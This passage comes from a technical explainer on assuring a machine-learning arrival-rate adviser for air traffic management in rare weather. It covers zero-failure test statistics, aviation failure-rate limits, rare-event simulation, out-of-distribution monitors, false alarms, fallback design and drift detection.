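The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the limit, the test would finish without a failure less than one time in 20.

The table applies this to freezing rain at the invented airport, assuming that the developers held each storm out of training in turn and that the adviser never recommended an unsafe rate. The last column uses averages of 4.4 hours and 0.8 storms a year.

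| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 22 hours, treated as independent | 12.7% | 5 years |
| 4 storms | 52.7% | 5 years |
| 10 storms | 25.9% | 12.5 years |
| 59 storms | 5% | 74 years |
| 2,995 hours, treated as independent | 0.1% | 680 years |
| 2,995 storms | 0.1% | About 3,700 years |

An adviser that handles four ice storms without failing could therefore still fail in half of all ice storms. A single failure in the four would raise the upper limit on its failure rate to 75%.

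### Between 4 trials and 22

Hours from the same storm are neither perfect copies nor independent, so the right number of trials lies somewhere between 4 and 22. For storms of m hours each, a common estimate of the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two hours in the same storm. Here n is 22 and m averages 5.5. If ρ is 0, all 22 hours count. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 6.8 independent hours, and the limit is roughly 36%. If it is 1, they are worth four. (The formula assumes storms of equal length. Unequal ones are worth slightly less.)

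With no failures to estimate ρ from, the developers can use the size of the adviser's errors instead. If the adviser is three landings too high in the first hour of a storm and still three too high in the sixth, ρ is close to 1 and they should count storms rather than hours.

### The failure rates that aviation allows

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out how rare an aircraft system failure must be, depending on how much harm it could do. The last column below applies the zero-failure limit to those figures.

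| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (4 months) |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion | 3 billion (342,000 years) |

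These figures are for equipment on aircraft. A US air traffic tool like the adviser would instead come under the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), under which staff describe the system, identify its hazards, and then analyse, assess and treat the risks. The aircraft figures are still a useful comparison because they count a significant increase in the crew's workload as a major failure, and a bad arrival rate in a storm could similarly increase controllers' workload.

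But a bad recommendation doesn't always lead to harm, since the traffic manager may reject it. We probably can't account for this by multiplying the adviser's failure rate by the chance that the manager misses the mistake. The FAA doesn't consider such calculations feasible for flight crews, and there is no obvious reason they would be easier for a traffic manager.

Averaging risk over the year would make failures in freezing rain almost disappear from the estimate, and the FAA largely rules this out for aircraft. A failure that matters only in certain operations or phases of flight has to meet the limit during those operations or phases, not on average over the whole flight. Applicants should also usually assume a probability of 1 for weather the aircraft is designed to handle, such as the very low visibility of Category III landings.

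Exceptions include a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off or landing, for which applicants may use a probability of 1 in 100 per flight. If they combine such a figure with the probability of a system failure, they must account for any dependence between the two. Independence is a poor assumption for a machine-learning model, because rare weather is often what makes it fail.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

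NASA researchers Butler and Finelli gave the classic version of this argument in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

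Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell steadily as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The size of aircraft fleets helps justify the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at a rate of one failure in a billion hours for a single system, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

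Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to 32. The adviser is such a system, and at that speed testers could run a million simulated hours in just over a day. But they lack real ice storms to test it on, and someone who knows how many aircraft could have landed in them.

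In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the same point about software in general. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was right.

Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, FAA guidance lets applicants rely on development assurance, meaning disciplined work on requirements, design and checking, with more rigour for more severe failures. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good practice helps, but object that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They would rather have a probability that shows limited confidence. They also say that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it, and they reject the idea, which others have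 attributed to them, that there is a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.

### What prior evidence can add

The zero-failure limit ignores everything the developers knew before the test. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief and update it. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

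t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another thousand without one. For separate trials, the matching rule gives the chance of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n trials. If the adviser has worked in all four ice storms so far, its chance of working in the fifth is 5/6, and its chance of failing is about 17%.

Records from elsewhere could improve on this. Suppose the same software has handled 40 independent ice storms at other airports without a failure. If those storms are as informative as local ones, adding them to the four local successes gives 44, and the chance of failure in the next storm falls to 1 in 46, or about 2%. If the other airports operate so differently that each of their storms is worth only a tenth of a local one, the chance of failure is 10%. The data don't determine that discount, and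 Littlewood and Strigini note that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists. The same rule limits what a good record with earlier products can show. After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product has a 92% chance of success.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their analysis it still falls far short of the evidence needed. In one example, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, an observer would have to more or less believe the million-hour figure before the test began.

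Another kind of prior belief is that the software may have no faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, study how operating without failure should change the probability that sufficiently simple software will never fail in a given environment. This reasoning can't apply to the adviser, because it already gives wrong rates in 2% of ordinary hours. It might apply to a short rule that caps the arrival rate during freezing rain. If the developers think there is a 50% chance that the rule is perfect, and that it would otherwise fail in 10% of ice storms, four storms without a failure raise the probability of perfection to 60% and forty raise it to 98.5%.

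### Why a second channel helps less than it seems

Running such a rule alongside the adviser might get around the testing problem if the two fail independently. If each fails in 10% of ice storms, both would then fail in only 1%. Butler and Finelli do the same kind of calculation for three programs that vote on each answer, each failing once in a million inputs. If the failures are independent, the combined failure rate is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

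In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also can't easily prove independence for very reliable systems, because if joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none.

One cause of joint failures is that some cases are hard for both systems. If one ice storm in ten is so severe that both the adviser and the rule get it wrong, and both are right in the rest, each fails in 10% of storms. The pair also fails in 10%, so adding the rule does not lower the failure rate.

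Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, also regard independence as unrealistic, but show how Bayesian inference can still take the system's structure into account. For the adviser, architecture is probably better used to make failures less harmful. If a wrong rate can cause only delay, the developers don't have to show a failure probability anywhere near as low as one in a billion.

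### Estimating the chance of a condition nobody has recorded

All these calculations concern conditions the developers have seen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses the others. If a collection of n independent episodes contains N₁ combinations of conditions that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next episode brings a new combination is about

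N₁ / n

We can estimate the chance that the next episode will have a new combination of conditions by removing each episode from the collection in turn and checking whether its combination appears in the rest. It will be missing only if it occurred once. If 12 of 500 episodes have such combinations, the estimate is 2.4%. Chance alone could easily have produced half or nearly twice as many single occurrences, so a range of roughly 1% to 4% is more realistic. At 2.4%, there is a 70% chance of at least one new combination in the next 50 episodes.

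Counting hours would distort the estimate and make the archive look more complete than it is. The shortest ice storm lasted two hours, so no freezing-rain condition that persisted through a whole storm would be counted exactly once. The estimate also depends on bin width, since almost every condition is new with very narrow bins and none is with very wide ones. The developers should therefore use the bins they chose for the coverage check. Even then, the estimate won't show which new combination will occur or whether it will be dangerous, and it can't account for a parameter missing from the list, such as the runway surface.

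The estimate also assumes that future episodes come from the same distribution as past ones. A warming climate may bring rain at the airport in months that used to bring snow. A new timetable may move the arrival peak into the late afternoon, when thunderstorms are most common, so that thunderstorms during peak arrivals go from rare to routine. The developers can partly check this assumption by using the first 400 episodes to estimate how many new combinations will appear in the last 100. If they expected two or three and found nine, conditions are probably changing and 2.4% is too low.

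### Reaching rare failures with fewer simulated runs

Simulation can supply storms that are missing from the data, but developers who sample conditions at random waste nearly all their runs on ordinary weather. To estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%, they need to observe around 100 failures, which takes about a million runs.

Importance sampling makes the rare condition common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Each run x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its real probability and q its probability in the simulation. The estimate is

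P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail

If freezing rain and runway closures were independent, they would coincide in 0.0015% of hours. If the developers simulate the combination in half of 1,000 runs and the adviser fails in 100 of those 500, each failure has a weight of 0.000015/0.5 = 0.00003, so the combination contributes 3 failures per million hours. Ordinary simulation would need about 33 million hours to produce 100 such failures. But the weights depend on the developers' own probabilities. If freezing rain makes closures ten times as likely, the true contribution is ten times as high, and more runs won't reveal the error.

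Subset simulation approaches the failure in stages. Its users might first find the runs in which the adviser accepts at least 5 aircraft too many, then start new runs from slightly altered versions of those and look for an excess of 10, then 15, then 20. If a tenth of the runs pass each stage, the probability of the last is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

With 1,000 runs per stage, that takes about 4,000 runs. The altered runs resemble the runs they were made from, so together they provide less information than 4,000 independent runs would, much as hours from the same storm provide less than independent hours.

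The result depends on how the simulation links the parameters. Stefani and colleagues describe work by Höhndorf and colleagues that combines subset simulation with vine copulas. A copula is a function that joins the separate distributions of several variables into one joint distribution, and a vine copula builds it from pairs of variables. This keeps the search away from implausible combinations, but every pair adds correlations to estimate. The search depends on how the variables move together in storms, while most of the adviser's data for estimating those correlations come from mild weather.

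Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Researchers have used it on ACAS X, a new generation of airborne collision-avoidance systems. A search algorithm runs a simulated encounter step by step and chooses the disturbances, such as a turn by the other aircraft or a sensor error. It gains points for causing a near-collision and loses points for choosing improbable disturbances. Over many attempts, it learns which sequences of disturbances score highest.

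For the adviser, the algorithm could control forecast errors, runway closures and the time at which fog clears. It would rank three independent mishaps with a probability of 10% each (1 in 1,000 together) above a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This makes it good at finding combinations of ordinary problems that experts overlook. However, it doesn't estimate the overall failure rate, and a search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that none exist. It can also only use disturbances that the simulator includes, so if the simulated runways never stay icy after the rain stops, it won't find failures caused by that ice.

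### Using AI forecasts to find extreme weather

Lancelin and colleagues trained an AI model on simulated weather. It gave the wrong frequencies for heatwaves but was very useful for choosing which climate simulations to continue. Their method, AI+RES, starts 400 runs of PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, on 2 July. Every five days, as the target week in early August approaches, the AI model makes 100 quick forecasts from each run's current state. The algorithm then duplicates the runs that seem to be heading for a heatwave, slightly perturbs the copies, and drops many of the others. Each run carries a weight that corrects for this selection, as in importance sampling.

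The researchers could check the answers against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs.

| Method | Result for seven-day heatwaves |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary runs | Accurate up to events expected about once in 50 years |
| 400 runs, selected by current temperature | Stalls at about once in 100 years, as if heatwaves could get no stronger |
| Statistical extrapolation from 400 ordinary runs | Range includes the right answer, but is up to four times as wide as that of AI+RES for events around once in 10,000 years |
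| 400 runs with AI+RES | Accurate up to about once in 50,000 years |

For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, AI+RES produced over 100 times as many examples as ordinary simulation for the same number of runs. The gain in precision was also above 100 for the US Midwest. For France it peaked at 25 for events expected about once in 2,500 years, and fell to 10 for the rarest. Lancelin and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to sampling error, since they estimated precision from only ten repeats. The speed-ups also leave out the computing time for the AI forecasts. In this experiment the AI model was only about ten times faster than PlaSim and had to make 100 forecasts for each run, so the actual speed-up was much smaller. Leaving out that time is more reasonable for the more computationally demanding climate models that researchers would want to use next.

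If the AI model picks the wrong runs, the search becomes less efficient, but the weights keep the estimate unbiased. If PlaSim produces too few heatwaves, the estimate will be wrong however well the search works. PlaSim's grid cells are about 2.8 degrees wide, and in these runs its sea temperatures repeat every year. The researchers say they did not examine how well its rare events match the real world. "Once in 10,000 years" here means once in 10,000 repeats of a summer that starts from the same weather on 2 July. For France, they chose starting weather that had led to the hottest target week in the AI model's 100 years of training data.

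For the adviser, a similar search would need a simulator that gets freezing rain, runway ice and landing rates right. A million simulated ice storms without a failure would put the upper limit at 3 in a million, but only for the simulated airport. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that matters, and the adviser would then fail in half of real ice storms, the expected failure rate is still

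0.1 × 0.5 = 5%

The four real storms are more useful here, provided nobody used them to tune the simulator. An adviser that fails in half of all ice storms would handle all four correctly only one time in 16. If the adviser does handle all four, the chance that the simulator is wrong in this way drops from 10% to about 0.7%, and the expected failure rate drops to about 0.3%. Four storms are much weaker evidence against a subtler error. If a wrong simulator meant failure in a tenth of ice storms, the adviser would handle all four correctly about two times in three, and the chance that the simulator is wrong would fall only from 10% to 7%.

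## Detecting unfamiliar conditions in operation and falling back safely

Testing can't rule out failures in ice storms, so the adviser's developers also need to limit the harm when a failure happens. A run-time monitor, which is separate from the model, checks during operation whether the model's current input or output can be trusted. When it raises an alarm, a simpler method or a person has to take over.

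### Inside the ODD but unlike the training data

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the stated limits, such as the adviser's 35-knot crosswind limit, while an out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training records.

Freezing rain with one runway closed passes the operational design domain (ODD) check because the ODD allows both conditions. It should fail the comparison with the training data if the record contains no hour with both. An input can also fail the ODD check but pass the comparison. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in the LARD runway data set, only 64% lay within the approach angles and positions of their ODD. They removed the others, which could have made an approach from outside the ODD closely resemble the training data.

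A model can also fail on inputs that pass both checks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, and a rare European sign is inside the ODD but hardly appears in the data. The car may also fail to learn a sign that passes both checks, because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. To catch that error, a monitor has to examine the model's internal calculations or its output. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring.

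None of these checks is likely to help on a clear morning with icy runways if the runway surface is not among the inputs.

### Flight tests with a person detector

The German Aerospace Center tested ODD monitoring on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that looks for people on the landing site through a downward-facing camera. Its ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team made twelve flights over mannequins and an empty site, recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random 587 of them by hand.

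| Labelled images | Precision (share of detections that were right) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits of the operational design domain (ODD) clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. But six of the twelve flights deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In normal service, most flights would stay inside the ODD, so the filter would raise the average much less. The network also missed about one mannequin in eight inside the ODD, and an ODD monitor can't prevent those errors.

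For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, so it met all three limits even though the images were badly blurred. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of contrast) were similar to those on the other flights, but edges made up at most 1% of each image with the tape and at least 10% without it. A check on the images could therefore have revealed a fault that the flight limits did not cover.

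### Limits, distances and disagreement

Range checks are the easiest monitors to build and verify. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) specifies them for a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, which no on-board sensor measures. The network uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, sampled over about 12 seconds. Rules mark each estimate as valid or invalid. For example, a rule might reject any input with one parameter below a certain limit and another above a different limit.

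On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, against a required limit of 3%. But Valot and colleagues report no results for the validity flag, so it is unclear how many bad estimates it would stop or how many good ones it would withhold. They leave the out-of-distribution detector to future work.

Rules for combinations of conditions quickly become hard to write by hand. The zones of influence that Christensen and colleagues draw around recorded conditions could serve the same purpose automatically. If developers also supply examples of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the zones around nearby records until each example scores below a set limit.

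Distance measures work without explicit limits. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues use to combine several image properties, allows for the way variables move together. For two variables, let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations each is from its mean, and let ρ be their correlation. The distance D is then

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) have a correlation of 0.9 at the invented airport. D is about 2 for an hour when both are two standard deviations above their means, and about 9 for an hour when the temperature is two above and the dew point two below. A range check would treat the two hours alike, although the second is much more unusual.

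This distance assumes that the records form a single cluster around one average. If they come from separate regimes, such as fog and thunderstorms, the average may describe weather that never occurs. Measuring the distance to the nearest regime, or to the few nearest records, avoids this problem.

Developers can apply the same measures to a network's internal representation, the intermediate numbers it calculates from an input. Dario and colleagues grouped these numbers for runways that their detector had found correctly, then drew a box around each group. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the numbers for a new input fall outside every box. Using the internal representation helps when raw inputs such as pixels are hard to compare. But if the network has learned to ignore a feature, two very different conditions may produce similar numbers.

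A monitor can also use the disagreement between several versions of a model. For example, it accepts the result if five versions of the adviser recommend between 38 and 41 landings, but raises an alarm if their recommendations range from 15 to 40. In the river-flow experiment described earlier, disagreement ranked predictions by reliability fairly well but badly understated the size of the errors. Developers should therefore set the alarm level from errors on held-out storms and not treat the spread as a margin of error.

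### How well monitors find errors

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the operational design domain (ODD). The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images, and the third used the bounding boxes. The detector made a mistake on 20.2% of the images. The percentages in the table were calculated from the published results.

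| Monitors in use | Images rejected | Rejected images that contained an error | Accepted images that contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Boxes around internal numbers | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, undetected errors fell from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but the monitors also rejected good images amounting to 31.1% of the total. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left errors in about 12%, so most of the reduction came from using the detector less. Only the boxes did clearly better than chance per rejected image. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

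They also added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images. The ODD monitor can't detect these changes, because the recorded position and angles of the aircraft stay the same. The image-property monitor caught every error in the noisy images, but only by rejecting nearly all of those images, including ones the detector had handled correctly. With a medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the images with errors. The result with the taped lens therefore doesn't hold for every kind of blur, even though both studies measured the same four properties.

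### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, described earlier for rare groups, uses a model's errors on set-aside records to put a range around its next answer. It ranks the errors from smallest to largest and, for a 90% range with 999 records, uses the 900th. If that error is 3 landings, a recommendation of 40 landings becomes a range of 37 to 43.

The range then has at least a 90% chance of containing the right rate, however good or bad the model is. This guarantee requires the new hour and the set-aside hours to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent hours from an unchanging mix of weather are exchangeable, but neighbouring hours of the same storm are not.

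The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose the range contains the right rate in 90.3% of ordinary hours but only 30% of low-visibility hours. With low visibility in 0.5% of hours, the overall figure is 90%. In a foggy January with low visibility in 10% of hours, it falls to

0.9 × 0.903 + 0.1 × 0.30 ≈ 84%

Weighting the set-aside errors to match a known new mix can correct this, but not for conditions that the set-aside records lack.

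Adaptive versions widen the range after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. A common rule is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(0.1 − mₜ)

Here aₜ is the target miss rate for hour t, and mₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.01, ten misses in a row lower the target from 10% to 1%, which makes the range much wider. These adjustments keep the long-run miss rate close to 10%. But the longest ice storm at the invented airport lasted ten hours, so the range would reach that width only as the storm ended. The method also requires the right rate for each past hour, which is often unknown because controllers were cautious.

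The same ranking can set an alarm threshold. The developers measure how far each set-aside record is from the training data, then set the alarm to trigger for any new hour further away than 99% of those records. If conditions stay the same, about 1% of hours will trigger an alarm, but the method doesn't guarantee that an ice storm will trigger one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of freezing-rain hours and gives a false alarm in 1% of all other hours. The table shows the result for the five-year record.

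| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing rain | 22 | About 22 |
| Everything else | 43,778 | About 438 |

Although the monitor is good by most standards, fewer than 5% of its freezing-rain alarms are real. Freezing rain is so rare that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 0.05%. Raising the alarm threshold would achieve this, but the monitor would probably also miss some freezing rain.

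A traffic manager would see about 110 false alarms for every ice storm, and could reasonably learn to ignore them. Nuisance alarms contributed to a fatal accident in 1997, when a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam. The FAA had restricted the airport's low-altitude warning system to reduce nuisance alarms, and US accident investigators listed this restriction as a contributing factor.

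Requiring alarms in two successive hours would remove only some of the false alarms, because unusual weather tends to last. It would also delay the warning by an hour, and the shortest ice storm lasted only two hours.

Hazards that an instrument can detect are better handled without a statistical monitor. For example, airports already measure and forecast freezing rain, so a simple rule is enough. The statistical monitor can then look for any condition in which the adviser is unreliable. If these conditions make up 2% of hours, the same detection and false-alarm rates give about 867 true alarms and 429 false ones, so about two thirds of the alarms are real.

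If the system switches to a fallback automatically, the manager's trust in the alarms matters less, but false alarms reduce capacity. If the fallback accepts two fewer landings an hour than the adviser would, 438 false alarms would remove up to 876 landing slots over five years. That loss may be acceptable at a quiet airport but not at a congested one.

### What takes over

The fallback can be a simpler method, a cautious default or a person working alone. NASA's He and Schumann studied a drone that follows the runway centreline using a camera and a neural network. Torens and colleagues describe a monitor in this system that checks for signs that the network is performing worse and switches to another network or a conventional controller. For the adviser, the simpler method is the printed table of standard rates. The developers have to test the table in storms as well, because switching to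 it would not make operations safer if it recommended 30 landings an hour on an icy runway.

Whenever the helicopter estimator's validity flag is false, crews could return to the deliberately pessimistic weight they use now. A cautious default for arrivals is harder to choose because it depends on how far ahead the manager is planning. Accepting only 12 landings an hour is cautious for flights that have not taken off. But if 40 aircraft are already on their way to land in the next hour, that limit leaves 28 of them circling or diverting. So for the next hour, the manager needs a plan for aircraft in the air as well as a lower rate.

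In the air-taxi study, the proposed fallback is the pilot. A warning light comes on when the monitor filters out an image, and a counter shows how many it has filtered out in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera picture and can look for people directly. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights did not test the handover.

The developers also have to decide when to switch the adviser back on. If visibility hovers around the 100-metre limit, a rule based on that limit alone could switch the adviser on and off every few minutes. They can prevent this by switching the adviser off below 100 metres and back on only after visibility has stayed above 200 metres for an hour.

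An earlier warning makes any handover easier. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (2022) describes monitors that learn to predict, from a sequence of observations, when a system is about to leave its ODD. The adviser can use the weather forecast to make this prediction, but with more false alarms. Under EASA's guidance, which Torens and colleagues quote, users should also get information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action.

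### When the tool withdraws in the worst weather

A serious objection to such fallbacks is that they remove the tool when the user is busiest and least practised at working without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work, so people lose practice, but they still have to handle the difficult cases that the designers could not automate.

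The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is strong evidence that this can happen. Ice crystals blocked the speed sensors as the aircraft crossed an area of tropical storms, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control in a stall, and everyone on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

If six managers shared the shifts equally at the invented airport, each would see about 44 minutes of freezing rain a year, so they would have little practice in it even if the adviser had never existed. If the adviser also stopped giving advice in thunderstorms, they would lose more, because each manager would otherwise gain about 29 hours of experience a year with its help.

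The runway tests show that a monitor can also shut off a tool that still works. In the heaviest artificial fog, the image-property monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71% of them. An error rate of 29% is far too high for landing an aircraft, but it might be tolerable in a planning tool if the alternative were worse.

A planner can have more time to respond than a pilot if bad weather is forecast. With four hours' notice of freezing rain, the planner can call in another controller and delay flights before they take off. The planner doesn't have that time when the rain arrives without warning, and a monitor that reacts only to current conditions gives no advance notice.

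Managers could also stay in practice by regularly working a shift without the adviser and replaying recorded storms in a simulator. Ordinary shifts maintain general skill, but only the replays give them practice with ice storms, and there are just four local ones to replay.

The developers could also remove only the recommendation and leave the rest of the display. During freezing rain, the display could show the forecast and the landing rates the airport achieved in its four past ice storms. The manager would then have the relevant evidence without a single number that looks more certain than it is.

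These replies don't prove that withdrawing advice is safer than giving imperfect advice. The developers could compare the two in simulated storms with managers who have relied on the adviser for several months. If those managers make better decisions with the adviser's rough advice than with the printed table, the developers should keep the advice and label it clearly.

### Recording rare events and detecting drift

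Under the guidance, there should also be a way to record the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. For the adviser, each record should include the forecast as issued, the recommendation, any alarm, the manager's decision and the number of landings.

Even a monitor with many false alarms is useful for finding rare events to add to the training data. Reviewing its 460 alarms would find nearly all 22 hours of freezing rain and take about a hundredth of the work of reviewing the full record. Reviewers should also check a random sample of hours without alarms, because otherwise they will collect only the failures that the monitor can already detect.

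Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment how to respond to alerts, including what to do at once, how to judge the impact and how to fix the cause. Retraining may not be the right response. For example, if a software module supplies temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the developers should correct the module.

The helicopter estimator's design is useful when developers need to retrain. Valot and colleagues store the network's learned parameters separately from the program code, so developers can replace the parameters without changing the code. Developers still have to test the new version on storms kept out of its training.

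Drift is distribution shift that happens gradually. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes run-time checks based on statistical distances, for which developers have to choose a threshold and a sample size. One of these, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For n independent readings compared with a much larger reference record, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

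1.36 / √n

With one reading a day for a month, the test's threshold is about 25 percentage points. The foggy January raises the share of low visibility from 0.5% to 10%, a gap of only 9.5 points, so the test would probably miss it. Detecting that gap would take about 205 daily readings. For rare conditions, the developers would do better to count the hours and compare them with past Januaries.

Checks on the inputs also can't detect when the right answer for the same inputs has changed, for example because new landing aids allow a higher landing rate in fog. The adviser's errors would eventually reveal the change, but with about 12 fog episodes a year, this could take a whole winter. The airport should therefore tell the developers about changes to equipment, procedures and staffing levels before they take effect.

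### Moving to another airport

EASA's definition of an ODD includes geographical restrictions, so an approval for one airport or control centre doesn't automatically cover another. To use the adviser at a new site, its developers would have to revise the ODD, compare it with that site's weather and layout, and show again that the data and model are adequate.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period on EASA's first proposed rules for AI closed in March 2026, and that the agency had not published its responses by September. The planned second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, and EASA's task includes adapting the requirements for airports.

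The monitor needs the same reassessment as the model. At a more humid airport, a threshold that flagged 1% of hours at the original site might flag 15%, or about 1,300 hours a year. Resetting the threshold on a year of local data would reduce the alarms, but if the monitor then treated all local weather as familiar, it could accept conditions that the adviser had never learned to handle. The developers should therefore check the adviser's errors in the new airport's weather before deciding which conditions the monitor may accept.
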